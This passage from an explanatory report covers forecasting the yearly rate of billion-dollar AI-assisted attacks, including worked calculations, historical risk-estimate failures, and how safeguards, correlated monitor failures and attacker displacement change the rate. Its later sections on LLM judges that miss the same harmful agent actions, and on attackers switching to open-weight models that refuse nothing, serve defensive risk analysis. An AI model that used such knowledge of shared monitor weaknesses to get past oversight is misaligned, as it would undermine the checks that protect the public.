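In the worked case, the forecaster can include the correction as another part of the linear pool. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pooled estimate rests on a serious mistake, in which case the forecaster would use the very wide distribution from the three quiet years alone. This doesn't count the record twice, because the fallback replaces the other estimates when they fail. The median stays at 0.07, and the 90% range widens from 0.010–0.45 to about 0.006–0.50. The change is small because the linear pool was already wide. The range from treating the estimates as independent measurements would widen much more, from 0.029–0.17 to about 0.015–0.26.

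A second argument reduces the correction if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in 10,000. Here, too, shared evidence weakens the benefit. If the panel's estimate and the causal model both rely on the assumption that attackers need scarce human expertise, both will fail when a new AI system removes that need.

### Revising the forecast after new events

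Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool whose weights change as evidence arrives. Each model's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what then happened:

new *w*ᵢ ∝ old *w*ᵢ × P(new data | model *i*).

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the true rate is one of the three medians in the worked case, each equally likely. The Poisson model then gives the probability of a year with no events, or with exactly one, for each rate.

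| Worked case (invented): hypothesis | Weight now | After a year with no event | After a year with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.133 a year (tail) | 33.3% | 31.5% | 55% |
| 0.06 a year (causal model) | 33.3% | 33.9% | 27% |
| 0.04 a year (panel) | 33.3% | 34.6% | 18% |

A quiet year hardly changes the weights because it was likely under all three hypotheses. With constant exposure, the highest rate's weight would fall below 10% after about 18 quiet years. A single event changes the weights more than a decade of quiet years does, and it raises the weighted average of the three rates from 0.078 to 0.097.

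The full distributions respond more strongly because each allows for a range of rates, and the evidence shifts the distributions as well as their weights. The linear pool's mean rate falls from 0.14 to 0.10 after a year with no events and rises to 0.28 after a year with one event. This mean is well above the median because of the pool's upper tail. The causal model keeps about a third of the weight after an event because its wide range already included high rates.

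Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian model averaging for AI risk and point to its success in weather forecasting. But weather forecasters can compare their models with new outcomes every day, while severe AI events are so rare that the models' weights will stay close to the forecaster's initial choices. The method also assumes that one of the models is true. *Forecast combinations* warns that, as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to a single model even if every candidate is wrong. Billion-dollar attacks are too rare for this to be a near-term concern, but smaller incidents could soon provide enough data to make one bad model look certain.

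Counting smaller incidents is still the quickest way to learn which estimate is closer. An exponent of 1 implies an expected 1.33 attacks above $100 million a year, while the exponent of 1.26 implied by the panel's estimate gives 0.73. A year without any such attacks would favour the panel's estimate by 1.8 to 1, whereas a year without a billion-dollar attack would favour it by only 1.1 to 1. Three attacks above $100 million in a year would favour the tail estimate by 3.3 to 1, slightly more than a single billion-dollar attack would.

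After a severe event, the forecaster should check that it meets the definition, including the requirement that AI helped at a step that mattered. Investigators may need months to establish whether AI did. Until then, the forecaster can average the updated and original forecasts, weighting the updated one by the probability that the event counts. If the attack used a route that the causal model left out, the forecaster needs a new model as well as new weights. If the panel meets again after the attack, its new estimate will already take the attack into account, so the forecaster should replace the panel's old estimate with the new one and not apply the Bayesian update to it as well.

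## How wide the stated range should be

Few readers can use a whole distribution, so the forecaster has to choose which of its numbers to publish. For the worked case, a short table of numbers from the equally weighted linear pool is enough.

| Worked case (invented) | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Event | an AI-assisted attack that causes at least $1 billion in damage at 2026 prices; one campaign counts once |
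| Conditions | AI use at its recent level, safeguards unchanged |
| Median rate | 0.07 a year |
| Mean rate | 0.14 a year |
| 90% range for the rate | 0.010 to 0.45 a year |
| Chance of at least one event | 11% in one year, 36% in five |
| Main assumptions | attack sizes follow a power law; the record misses few large attacks; the three estimates deserve equal weight |
| Main sources of uncertainty | how quickly attacks become rarer with size; how many ambitious attempts occur |

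The last two rows show which news should change the forecast. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it, so that whoever maintains the forecast can see which assumptions a new event has overturned. Participants in their workshop generally agreed that forecasts should be revised when the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable model is released, and not only on a fixed schedule.

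A forecast is also more useful if it names the kinds of attack that contribute most to the rate. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. Similarly, a bank that knows only the rate of billion-dollar attacks lacks information it needs to decide what to defend.

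A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance that the pooled estimate rests on a serious mistake should publish the wider range that allows for it, 0.006 to 0.50.

### Mean or median

Because the pool's mean is twice its median, readers need to know which one suits their decision. An insurer who would pay $200 million after each severe event should use the mean of 0.14 events a year and expect $28 million in annual claims. Premiums based on the median would cover half of that. Anyone who weighs the cost of a safeguard against the damage it prevents also needs the mean.

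The rate is equally likely to be above or below the median. A regulator who will tolerate up to 0.1 severe events a year needs to know the chance that the rate exceeds 0.1, which is 38%. The correct chance of an event within five years is 36%, whereas using only the median rate would give 30%, and using only the mean would give 50%.

The mean is also more sensitive to assumptions than the median. About a third of it comes from rates above 0.45, which have only a 5% chance in the pooled distribution. If the causal model's range extended a factor of 30 either side of its central value instead of a factor of 10, the pooled median would stay at 0.07, but the mean would rise to 0.25. An insurer still needs the mean, because it has to pay the claims if the rate turns out to be high. Bates argues that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, which is fair if the aim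 is to describe what the world is probably like.

It can be unclear whether a survey answer is the mean or the median of a forecaster's beliefs about a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the usual scoring rules reward reporting the mean, although most people would probably call the median their "true belief". An organiser can avoid the ambiguity by asking for percentiles.

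### Other ways to state the uncertainty

| Format | Worked case (invented) |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | a curve, or a list of percentiles |
| Order-of-magnitude bands | 5% below 0.01 a year, 57% from 0.01 to 0.1, 37% from 0.1 to 1, 1% above 1 |
| Probability bounds | a chance of between 22% and 51% of at least one event in five years |
| Verbal labels | an event next year is "unlikely"; confidence in the forecast is low |

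A full distribution lets readers calculate the numbers they need, though a smooth curve can look more precise than the guesses behind it. Bands make that imprecision clearer. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that where data are poor, combining several weak sources can at least give an order of magnitude. But a forecaster who publishes only the most likely band, 0.01 to 0.1, leaves out 43% of the probability.

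Reporting probability bounds avoids pooling the estimates. In the worked case, the panel's estimate implies a 22% chance of an event within five years and the tail estimate implies 51%, so the forecaster reports both and doesn't have to defend any weights. However, the most extreme source sets each bound, even if its estimate was careless. An insurer also can't set a premium from a range alone. Jackson and colleagues suggest matching the estimate to its use. Enforcing a risk threshold may call for an upper bound, while choosing between safeguards may need only the direction of an effect.

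Words are the least precise way to state a probability. On the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10%, so yearly chances of 9% and 0.2% can get the same label. Numbers can be misunderstood too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Verbal labels are more useful for describing the evidence, which the range alone doesn't show, as in "low confidence, because no severe event has occurred."

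### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

People who state ranges usually make them too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions, and 426 of 1,000 answers fell outside the ranges. Specialists do no better on their own subject. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected forecasts of stock market returns over several years from American chief financial officers, whose 80% ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time. If the errors were roughly normal and centred in the right place, both groups needed ranges nearly three times as wide to be right as often as they expected.

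Structured elicitation should help, but only about a quarter of the experts in Cooke's 49 studies passed his accuracy test. So it seems sensible to widen a panel's range unless its members have a record of giving well-calibrated ranges. Suppose the panel in the worked case gives 90% ranges that would contain the truth only 60% of the time. Converting its 60% range to a 90% one, using the same method as for the panellists' own ranges, widens it from a factor of 4 either way to a factor of 15, or from 0.01–0.16 to about 0.003–0.6. The pooled range grows much less, from 0.010–0.45 to about 0.005–0.57, because the causal model's wide range already covered most of that span.

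### Reactors

Nuclear engineers have estimated the rate of core damage for half a century, which makes their work the longest test of causal models for disasters. In an early attempt in the 1960s, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a contractor used limited operating data to estimate that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation, which did not reassure the US Atomic Energy Commission. An NRC history describes calculations for the same project that put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The commission rejected these numbers as impossibly optimistic and attributed the error to accidents in which one cause disables several systems.

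The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most later estimates for individual plants are between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared such figures with the world's 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation.

| Estimate per reactor-year | Expected events | Observed events |
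|---|---|---|
| Core melt, 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 0.5 to 0.75 | 3 to 5 |
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 (high end of later estimates) | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radioactivity, 1 in 100,000 (high end) | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 |

The observed numbers are ranges because the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 could count as one event or three. Sornette and colleagues call the gaps worrisome but warn that such small counts can't support broad conclusions. They are right to be careful about core damage, because if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more events would still be 8% to 19%. The record of large releases is stronger evidence, since even two large releases had at most about a 1% chance.

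To get more data, Sornette and colleagues examined 99 nuclear incidents that killed someone or cost at least $50,000. The losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, and by this measure the older engineering models understated the frequency of billion-dollar accidents about a hundredfold. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, incidents became roughly 70% rarer, but the proportion that became very costly did not change. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that safety analysis "dramatically underestimates the risk of accidents".

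Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, attribute this bias to calculations that cannot represent the dependence between the events that start accidents and the protections that should stop them. At Fukushima, for example, emergency power worked after the earthquake until the tsunami disabled it.

Defenders of WASH-1400 reply that the comparison is unfair because the study analysed only two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American light-water plants have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number over that period is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%, so the American record hardly contradicts the study. The physicist Robert Budnitz, who served on a committee that reviewed WASH-1400, said four decades later that it had missed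 no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". A 1990 study with 15 more years of data reached similar results.

The Three Mile Island accident supports both sides. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator error, and the accident involved both. But the study had not identified the sequence that occurred, in which operators misread their instruments and switched off pumps they needed.

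Budnitz's committee praised the method in 1978 but found that the study had substantially understated its uncertainties. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts how the committee condemned a summary whose "soothing tones" ignored the uncertainty. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had compared a major accident to drawing four of a kind in poker twice, although the odds in poker are known exactly. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary two months before the Three Mile Island accident. A causal model of AI risk can likewise identify the right weak points and still give a range that is far too narrow.

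### The Space Shuttle

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lowest. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia.

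The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right. The record therefore rules out the managers' estimate and fits the engineers', but it isn't enough to estimate the rate much more precisely. The gamma-Poisson method with Jeffreys's prior gives a 90% range from 1 in 240 to 1 in 24 per flight. That range assumes the risk stayed the same throughout, whereas NASA's later analysis put it at about 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last.

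Critics cite the managers' number as proof that organisations produce the risk estimates they want, but defenders of risk modelling can answer that the number didn't come from a serious model. According to the same NRC history, NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s and backed away from them because the results were so uncertain. Both points seem correct. Organisations dislike very wide ranges, and one that discards them may end up using a confident guess instead.

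### Tests of forecasts about AI

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved. Participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. All four results reflect the same surge in AI ability, so they count as fewer than four independent tests.

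The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Shifting every forecast in the same direction would therefore not have helped.

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than simple forecasts that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend. A forecaster of severe AI events should publish a simple extrapolation next to any expert estimate, so that readers can see what the experts added. The tournament also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction, so we can't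 use its results to decide whose long-range estimates to trust.

A laboratory experiment provided a test closer to misuse. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt biology tasks modeled on reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading language models. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

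In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

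Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, although with only 17 virologists the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but they may have been less wrong about uplift. Their medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated a typical gain of 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

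Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted those results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

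The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If AI-assisted novices were the only danger, a fivefold increase in their success rate would raise the risk about fivefold. The smaller rise is consistent with such novices accounting for about a third of the original 0.3%.

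The forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together after the trial. They may have learned something, but they had also seen one another's answers. Their forecasts for the next trial look too close together to serve as a range for its result. The median forecast for a 2026 repeat was a 7% success rate with AI, and half the forecasters answered between 6% and 7.5%. Even if 7% were right, chance alone would spread the result of a 77-person group from about 3% to 12%.

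The result will also soon be out of date. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world effects. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make. Anyone who lowered a risk estimate because of the trial should be ready to raise it again.

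### Scoring a range

A forecaster could make every 90% range contain the truth by making it absurdly wide. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a 90% range from *l* to *u*, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + 20 × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range),

and lower is better. The 20 comes from the 5% chance on each side. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the score, and it saves 20 whenever the outcome lies above the range. The two balance when the chance of that is one in 20, so forecasters do best by stating their true 5th and 95th percentiles.

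Suppose two forecasters predict next year's number of AI-assisted attacks above $10 million in the worked case. The first gives a range of 8 to 20, and the second gives 10 to 15. If 13 occur, the first scores 12 and the second scores 5, which is better because lower scores are better. If 18 occur, the first still scores 12, but the second scores 5 + 20 × 3 = 65 because 18 is 3 above the top of the second range.

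The method needs an observed outcome, but nobody can observe a rate directly. Nearly every forecaster would give a range of zero to one for the number of billion-dollar attacks next year, and a single attack would not prove that a forecast of 0.07 a year was too low. If the true rate were 0.14 a year, it would take about 110 years of records, on average, to favour that rate over 0.07 by 20 to 1. If the rate of attacks above $10 million doubled from 13.3 a year to 26.6, it would take about seven months of records to favour the higher rate by the same odds.

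Forecasters therefore have to test the parts of a forecast and forecasts of related events that happen more often. In the worked case, they could give 90% ranges for quantities such as the number of intrusions, the share that spread undetected and the number of attacks above $10 million. Twenty independent ranges would be enough for a rough check. If a forecaster's ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, the chance that at least 16 of the 20 are right is 96%. If they contain it only 60% of the time, the chance is 5%.

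The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes an early precursor analysis of nuclear reactors. The 1982 analysis found 52 significant events in 19,400 reports covering 11 years. For AI, Jackson and colleagues suggest experiments that measure how much a model helps novice hackers. They recommend comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before adding those results to the risk model, because data used to build a model can't also be used to test it.

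A model that passes such tests could still give the wrong total, because it could predict every step correctly but combine the steps wrongly. Wortman and colleagues raise this objection about reactors. Jackson and colleagues admit that a model can't be shown to be valid until someone checks it against outcomes, and that waiting for those outcomes would defeat its purpose.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

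Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They argue from political legitimacy that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning open releases of AI models. A probability that drives such a decision therefore needs a justification, and they see only three ways to convince a sceptic: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

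Some researchers argue that neither past cases nor theory can show how likely it is that someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but these researchers find none of them suitable. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects an impact's energy to its frequency, but in these researchers' view nobody has such a model for technological progress and government.

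Forecasters must then rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also favours higher estimates, since the penalty is unlimited for giving zero to something that happens but very small for overestimating a tiny risk.

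They use a thought experiment to test whether a good track record could show whose judgement to trust. One forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never reports a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, an evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

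This premise is weaker than it looks, because the two forecasters in the thought experiment answer different questions, and only one question in 100 concerns an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same 1,000 questions about such rare events, about five of the events would happen, while the cautious forecaster's answers would imply at least ten. That difference would usually be visible. Such a test is conceivable for rare but smaller events, but not for extinction, because no one can assemble 1,000 similar questions about extinction and wait for the answers.

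The other premises are also much weaker when the event is a billion-dollar attack, because forecasters have past losses to count and steps to observe. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using even extinction forecasts for private decisions, which would include an insurer's. But their demand for justification still applies to a regulator who uses the pool from the worked case. Its 90% range spans a factor of 45, several inputs are guesses, and, as they point out, no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong. The 20% allowance for a mistake is a judgement, and the forecaster should label it as one.

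Better forecasts of smaller events may not improve forecasts of extinction. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal doubts this, arguing that AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend, and that data on those deaths would describe today's technology anyway. The objection seems right for extinction, but it is weaker for forecasts of events closer in time and size to those on record.

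In an essay, Narayanan and Kapoor urge governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions would make it worse, and a policy should also do well if the risk is high. Choosing a policy that suits a range of estimates also requires someone to state the range.

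Another reader pointed out that a forecast of asteroid impacts might be close to zero because the forecaster expects people to deflect any dangerous asteroid. If a government cancelled the deflection programme because the number was low, it would raise the risk. This problem affects small events as much as large ones.

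## How safeguards change the forecast rate

The published forecast for the worked case, 0.07 severe events a year, holds only while safeguards stay as they are. Regulators and AI companies can strengthen those safeguards, so they also need to know how much that would lower the rate.

### Where safeguards enter the calculation

A safeguard can reduce the number of attempts, make one step of an attack less likely to succeed, help defenders detect the attack sooner, or limit the damage. Each effect changes one input of the causal model, which gave a rate of 0.06.

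| Effect | Example inside an AI system | Example outside it | Worked case (invented): change in input | New rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer attempts | identity checks and account bans | arrests of criminal groups | attempts fall from 50 to 40 | 0.048 |
| Lower success at a step | training the model to refuse | faster software patching | chance of getting in falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.03 |
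| Earlier detection | monitoring of users' requests | monitoring of company networks | chance of spreading undetected falls from 0.3 to 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Less damage | limits on what an AI agent may do | backups and frozen payments | chance of reaching $1 billion falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.03 |

All four changes together would cut the rate to 0.008, provided that their effects don't overlap and attackers don't respond.

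The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes the limits of individual safeguards. Refusal training changes a model's behavior but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Removing that knowledge from the training data can make the model worse at helping with vaccines. Monitoring catches some misuse but also blocks some legitimate scientists.

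Safeguards outside the AI system have a major advantage in that they work whichever AI model the attacker used, or if the attacker used none, but they also have limits. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but this protects only against attackers who need to place an order. Software patches protect only the people who have installed them, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that AI can turn a published security fix into a working attack before users receive the update.

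### Failure on demand

Safety engineers describe a barrier by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. A sprinkler system that stays dry in one fire out of 100 has a failure probability of 1%. The yearly rate of disasters is the number of times per year that barriers are needed, multiplied by the chance that every barrier fails.

The causal model already has this form if each step in its event tree is treated as the failure of a safeguard. Of the ten intrusions a year, network monitoring fails to stop 30%, the protections around shared systems fail 10% of the time, and efforts to keep damage below $1 billion fail 20% of the time. Adding another safeguard with a 10% failure probability would reduce the rate from 0.06 to 0.006 a year.

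Even mediocre safeguards look powerful in combination when their failure rates are multiplied together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the arithmetic for safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, ten such techniques would all fail together once in ten billion cases.

A forecaster also has to check whether a safeguard's failure probability is per request or per attacker. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. An attacker who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer bans the account after five requests, the chance is only 5%. To forecast a yearly rate of attacks, the forecaster needs the probability per attacker.

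### Barriers that fail together

Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time would fail together 1% of the time if they were independent. But barriers often share a weakness. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, warns that layers fail together when they share training data, underlying models, rules about what to block, or infrastructure.

Reliability engineers represent this with a beta factor, β, the share of a barrier's failures that come from a cause affecting all the barriers. If each barrier fails with probability *p*, the chance that two fail together is approximately

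β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the chance that both barriers fail is 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 1.8%, nearly double the 1% for independent barriers. This modest common cause matters more as barriers are added. Three independent barriers would all fail 0.1% of the time, but three that share the common cause would all fail 1.07% of the time, and ten would still all fail about 1% of the time. *SAGE* proves the general result that extra layers can't guarantee a failure probability below that of the common cause.

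Common causes can account for far more than one in ten failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested barriers that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test set included 560 actions that a barrier should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%. Both missed 5.2%, which would require a β of about 0.46. On a log scale, adding the second judge reduced misses by about a third as much as adding an independent barrier would have.

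A judge combined with a set of fixed rules did much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. When Yang added more rules, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed, so they added no protection to the combined system.

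These results come from a fixed set of examples, with no attacker adapting to the barriers. Someone who studied both barriers could look for actions that both would miss. The rules missed 53% of the examples from outside their usual subject matter. Yang also could not tell how much of the overlap between judges came from a shared weakness and how much from some cases being harder, but the effect on the forecast is the same.

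*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an older software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. A later replication with 48 AI-written programs also found substantial common failures. Other research the paper describes found that language models make more correlated errors as they become more capable, so adding a second, better model as a monitor may help less than one would expect from its accuracy.

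### The baseline trap

Past data already include the effects of existing safeguards. A forecaster who takes a rate from recent incidents and then lowers it to account for refusal training, patching and police work counts those safeguards twice. The forecaster should adjust the rate for safeguards only if they expect them to become stronger or weaker than they are now.

Applying an AI safeguard's effect to the total risk, instead of only the risk AI adds, can make a forecast much too low. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, the baseline risk of 0.15% a year already allows for attackers whom existing defences would catch or stop. More capable AI without new safeguards adds about 0.85 percentage points, for a total of 1.0%. If safeguards on AI models stopped 90% of the added risk, the remaining risk would be roughly 0.15% + 0.085%, or 0.24%. Multiplying the whole 1.0% by 0.1 instead gives 0.1%,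 which is below the baseline even though a safeguard on an AI model can't prevent attacks that didn't need the model.

In the worked case, suppose that 70% of the risk would pass through AI models with safeguards if those safeguards did nothing, and 30% would pass through other routes. Present safeguards stop half of the first part. If *U* is the rate with no safeguards on AI models, then

0.07 = *U* × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.65*U*,

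so *U* is 0.108 severe events a year. If safeguards stopped 90% of the first part, the rate would be 0.108 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3), or 0.040. If they stopped 99%, it would be 0.033. A forecaster who treated 0.07 as the rate without safeguards would get 0.026 and 0.021 instead, and would promise a reduction of about two-thirds where the correct one is closer to half.

Safeguards may also have changed during the period the data cover. If safeguards stopped an average of 30% of the first part over the three recorded years, the record reflects a rate of 0.79*U*, compared with 0.65*U* today. The forecaster should then lower the estimate from smaller attacks by 18% before pooling it with the other estimates.

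### Displacement

These figures assume that a blocked attacker gives up. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. Some will find a model with weaker safeguards, while others will lose patience or attract security staff's attention.

Let *s* be the share of attacks that safeguards stop and *d* the share of stopped attacks that succeed by another route. The rate becomes

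λ = *U* × (0.7 × (1 − *s*(1 − *d*)) + 0.3).

If half of the stopped attacks succeed elsewhere, *d* is 0.5. Today's safeguards must then be preventing less than the first calculation implied, so *U* is only 0.085, and better safeguards also help less.

| Worked case (invented): share of attacks through safeguarded models that safeguards stop | Rate if blocked attackers give up | Rate if half succeed by another route |
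|---|---|---|
| 50% (present) | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| 99% | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| 100% | 0.032 | 0.055 |

Displacement matters much more here than improving safeguards from 90% to 99%. Safeguards of 90% cut the rate by 43% if no attacks are displaced, but by only 17% if half are. The 70% safeguarded share is another guess with a large effect. With 90% safeguards and no displacement, the rate would be 0.051 if that share were 50% and 0.024 if it were 90%.

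How many attackers switch depends on how good their alternatives are. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating safeguard failures, published in November 2026, reflects this. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a failure gets the lowest score for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, and that comparison changes as the tools improve. Similarly, when a safeguard succeeds, it prevents little harm if the help it blocks is freely available elsewhere.

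Displacement can also lower the forecast rate without reducing the harm. If blocked attackers return to older tools and still cause $1 billion in damage, their attacks no longer count as AI-assisted in the worked case. A regulator who wants to know how much harm a safeguard prevents should therefore look at all large attacks as well as the AI-assisted ones.

### The floor

Even perfect safeguards on the covered models would leave 0.032 severe events a year, or 0.055 with displacement. These events would come from attacks through other routes, including open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A developer can't recall a published model, ban its users or repair its safeguards later.

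Some of these models have very weak safeguards to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. British and American government testers found that a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, also refused none of their hacking tasks, though it was less capable than the best closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

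*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models lagged frontier models in hacking ability by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that the four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated network attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at the longer end of AISI's mid-2026 range. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in early 2026.

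A six-month lag before unprotected models catch up limits how much safeguards on closed models can lower the rate in a long forecast. Suppose only the newest closed models can assist an attack today, safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and an unprotected model with the same ability becomes available after six months. If the number of attempts stays constant, the safeguards stop about 45% of attempts in the first year and 9% over five years. In the worked case, if the share of the risk on other routes grew from 30% to 50% while *U* stayed at 0.108, the rate with 90% safeguards would rise from 0.040 to 0.059.

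The delay still helps if defenders use it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls it an "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that a capability is coming and malicious users getting it. Software companies can use those months to find and fix flaws, which reduces the risk on every route. If their work halved an attacker's chance of getting into a network, the rate with 90% safeguards would fall from 0.040 to 0.020. Improving the safeguards on closed models from 90% to 99% would lower the rate only to 0.033.

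### How well safeguards hold

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers mostly describe their safeguards by comparing them with those of their own previous models. These comparisons show whether a company has improved, but not how its models compare with other companies' models, so tests by outsiders are more useful for a forecast.

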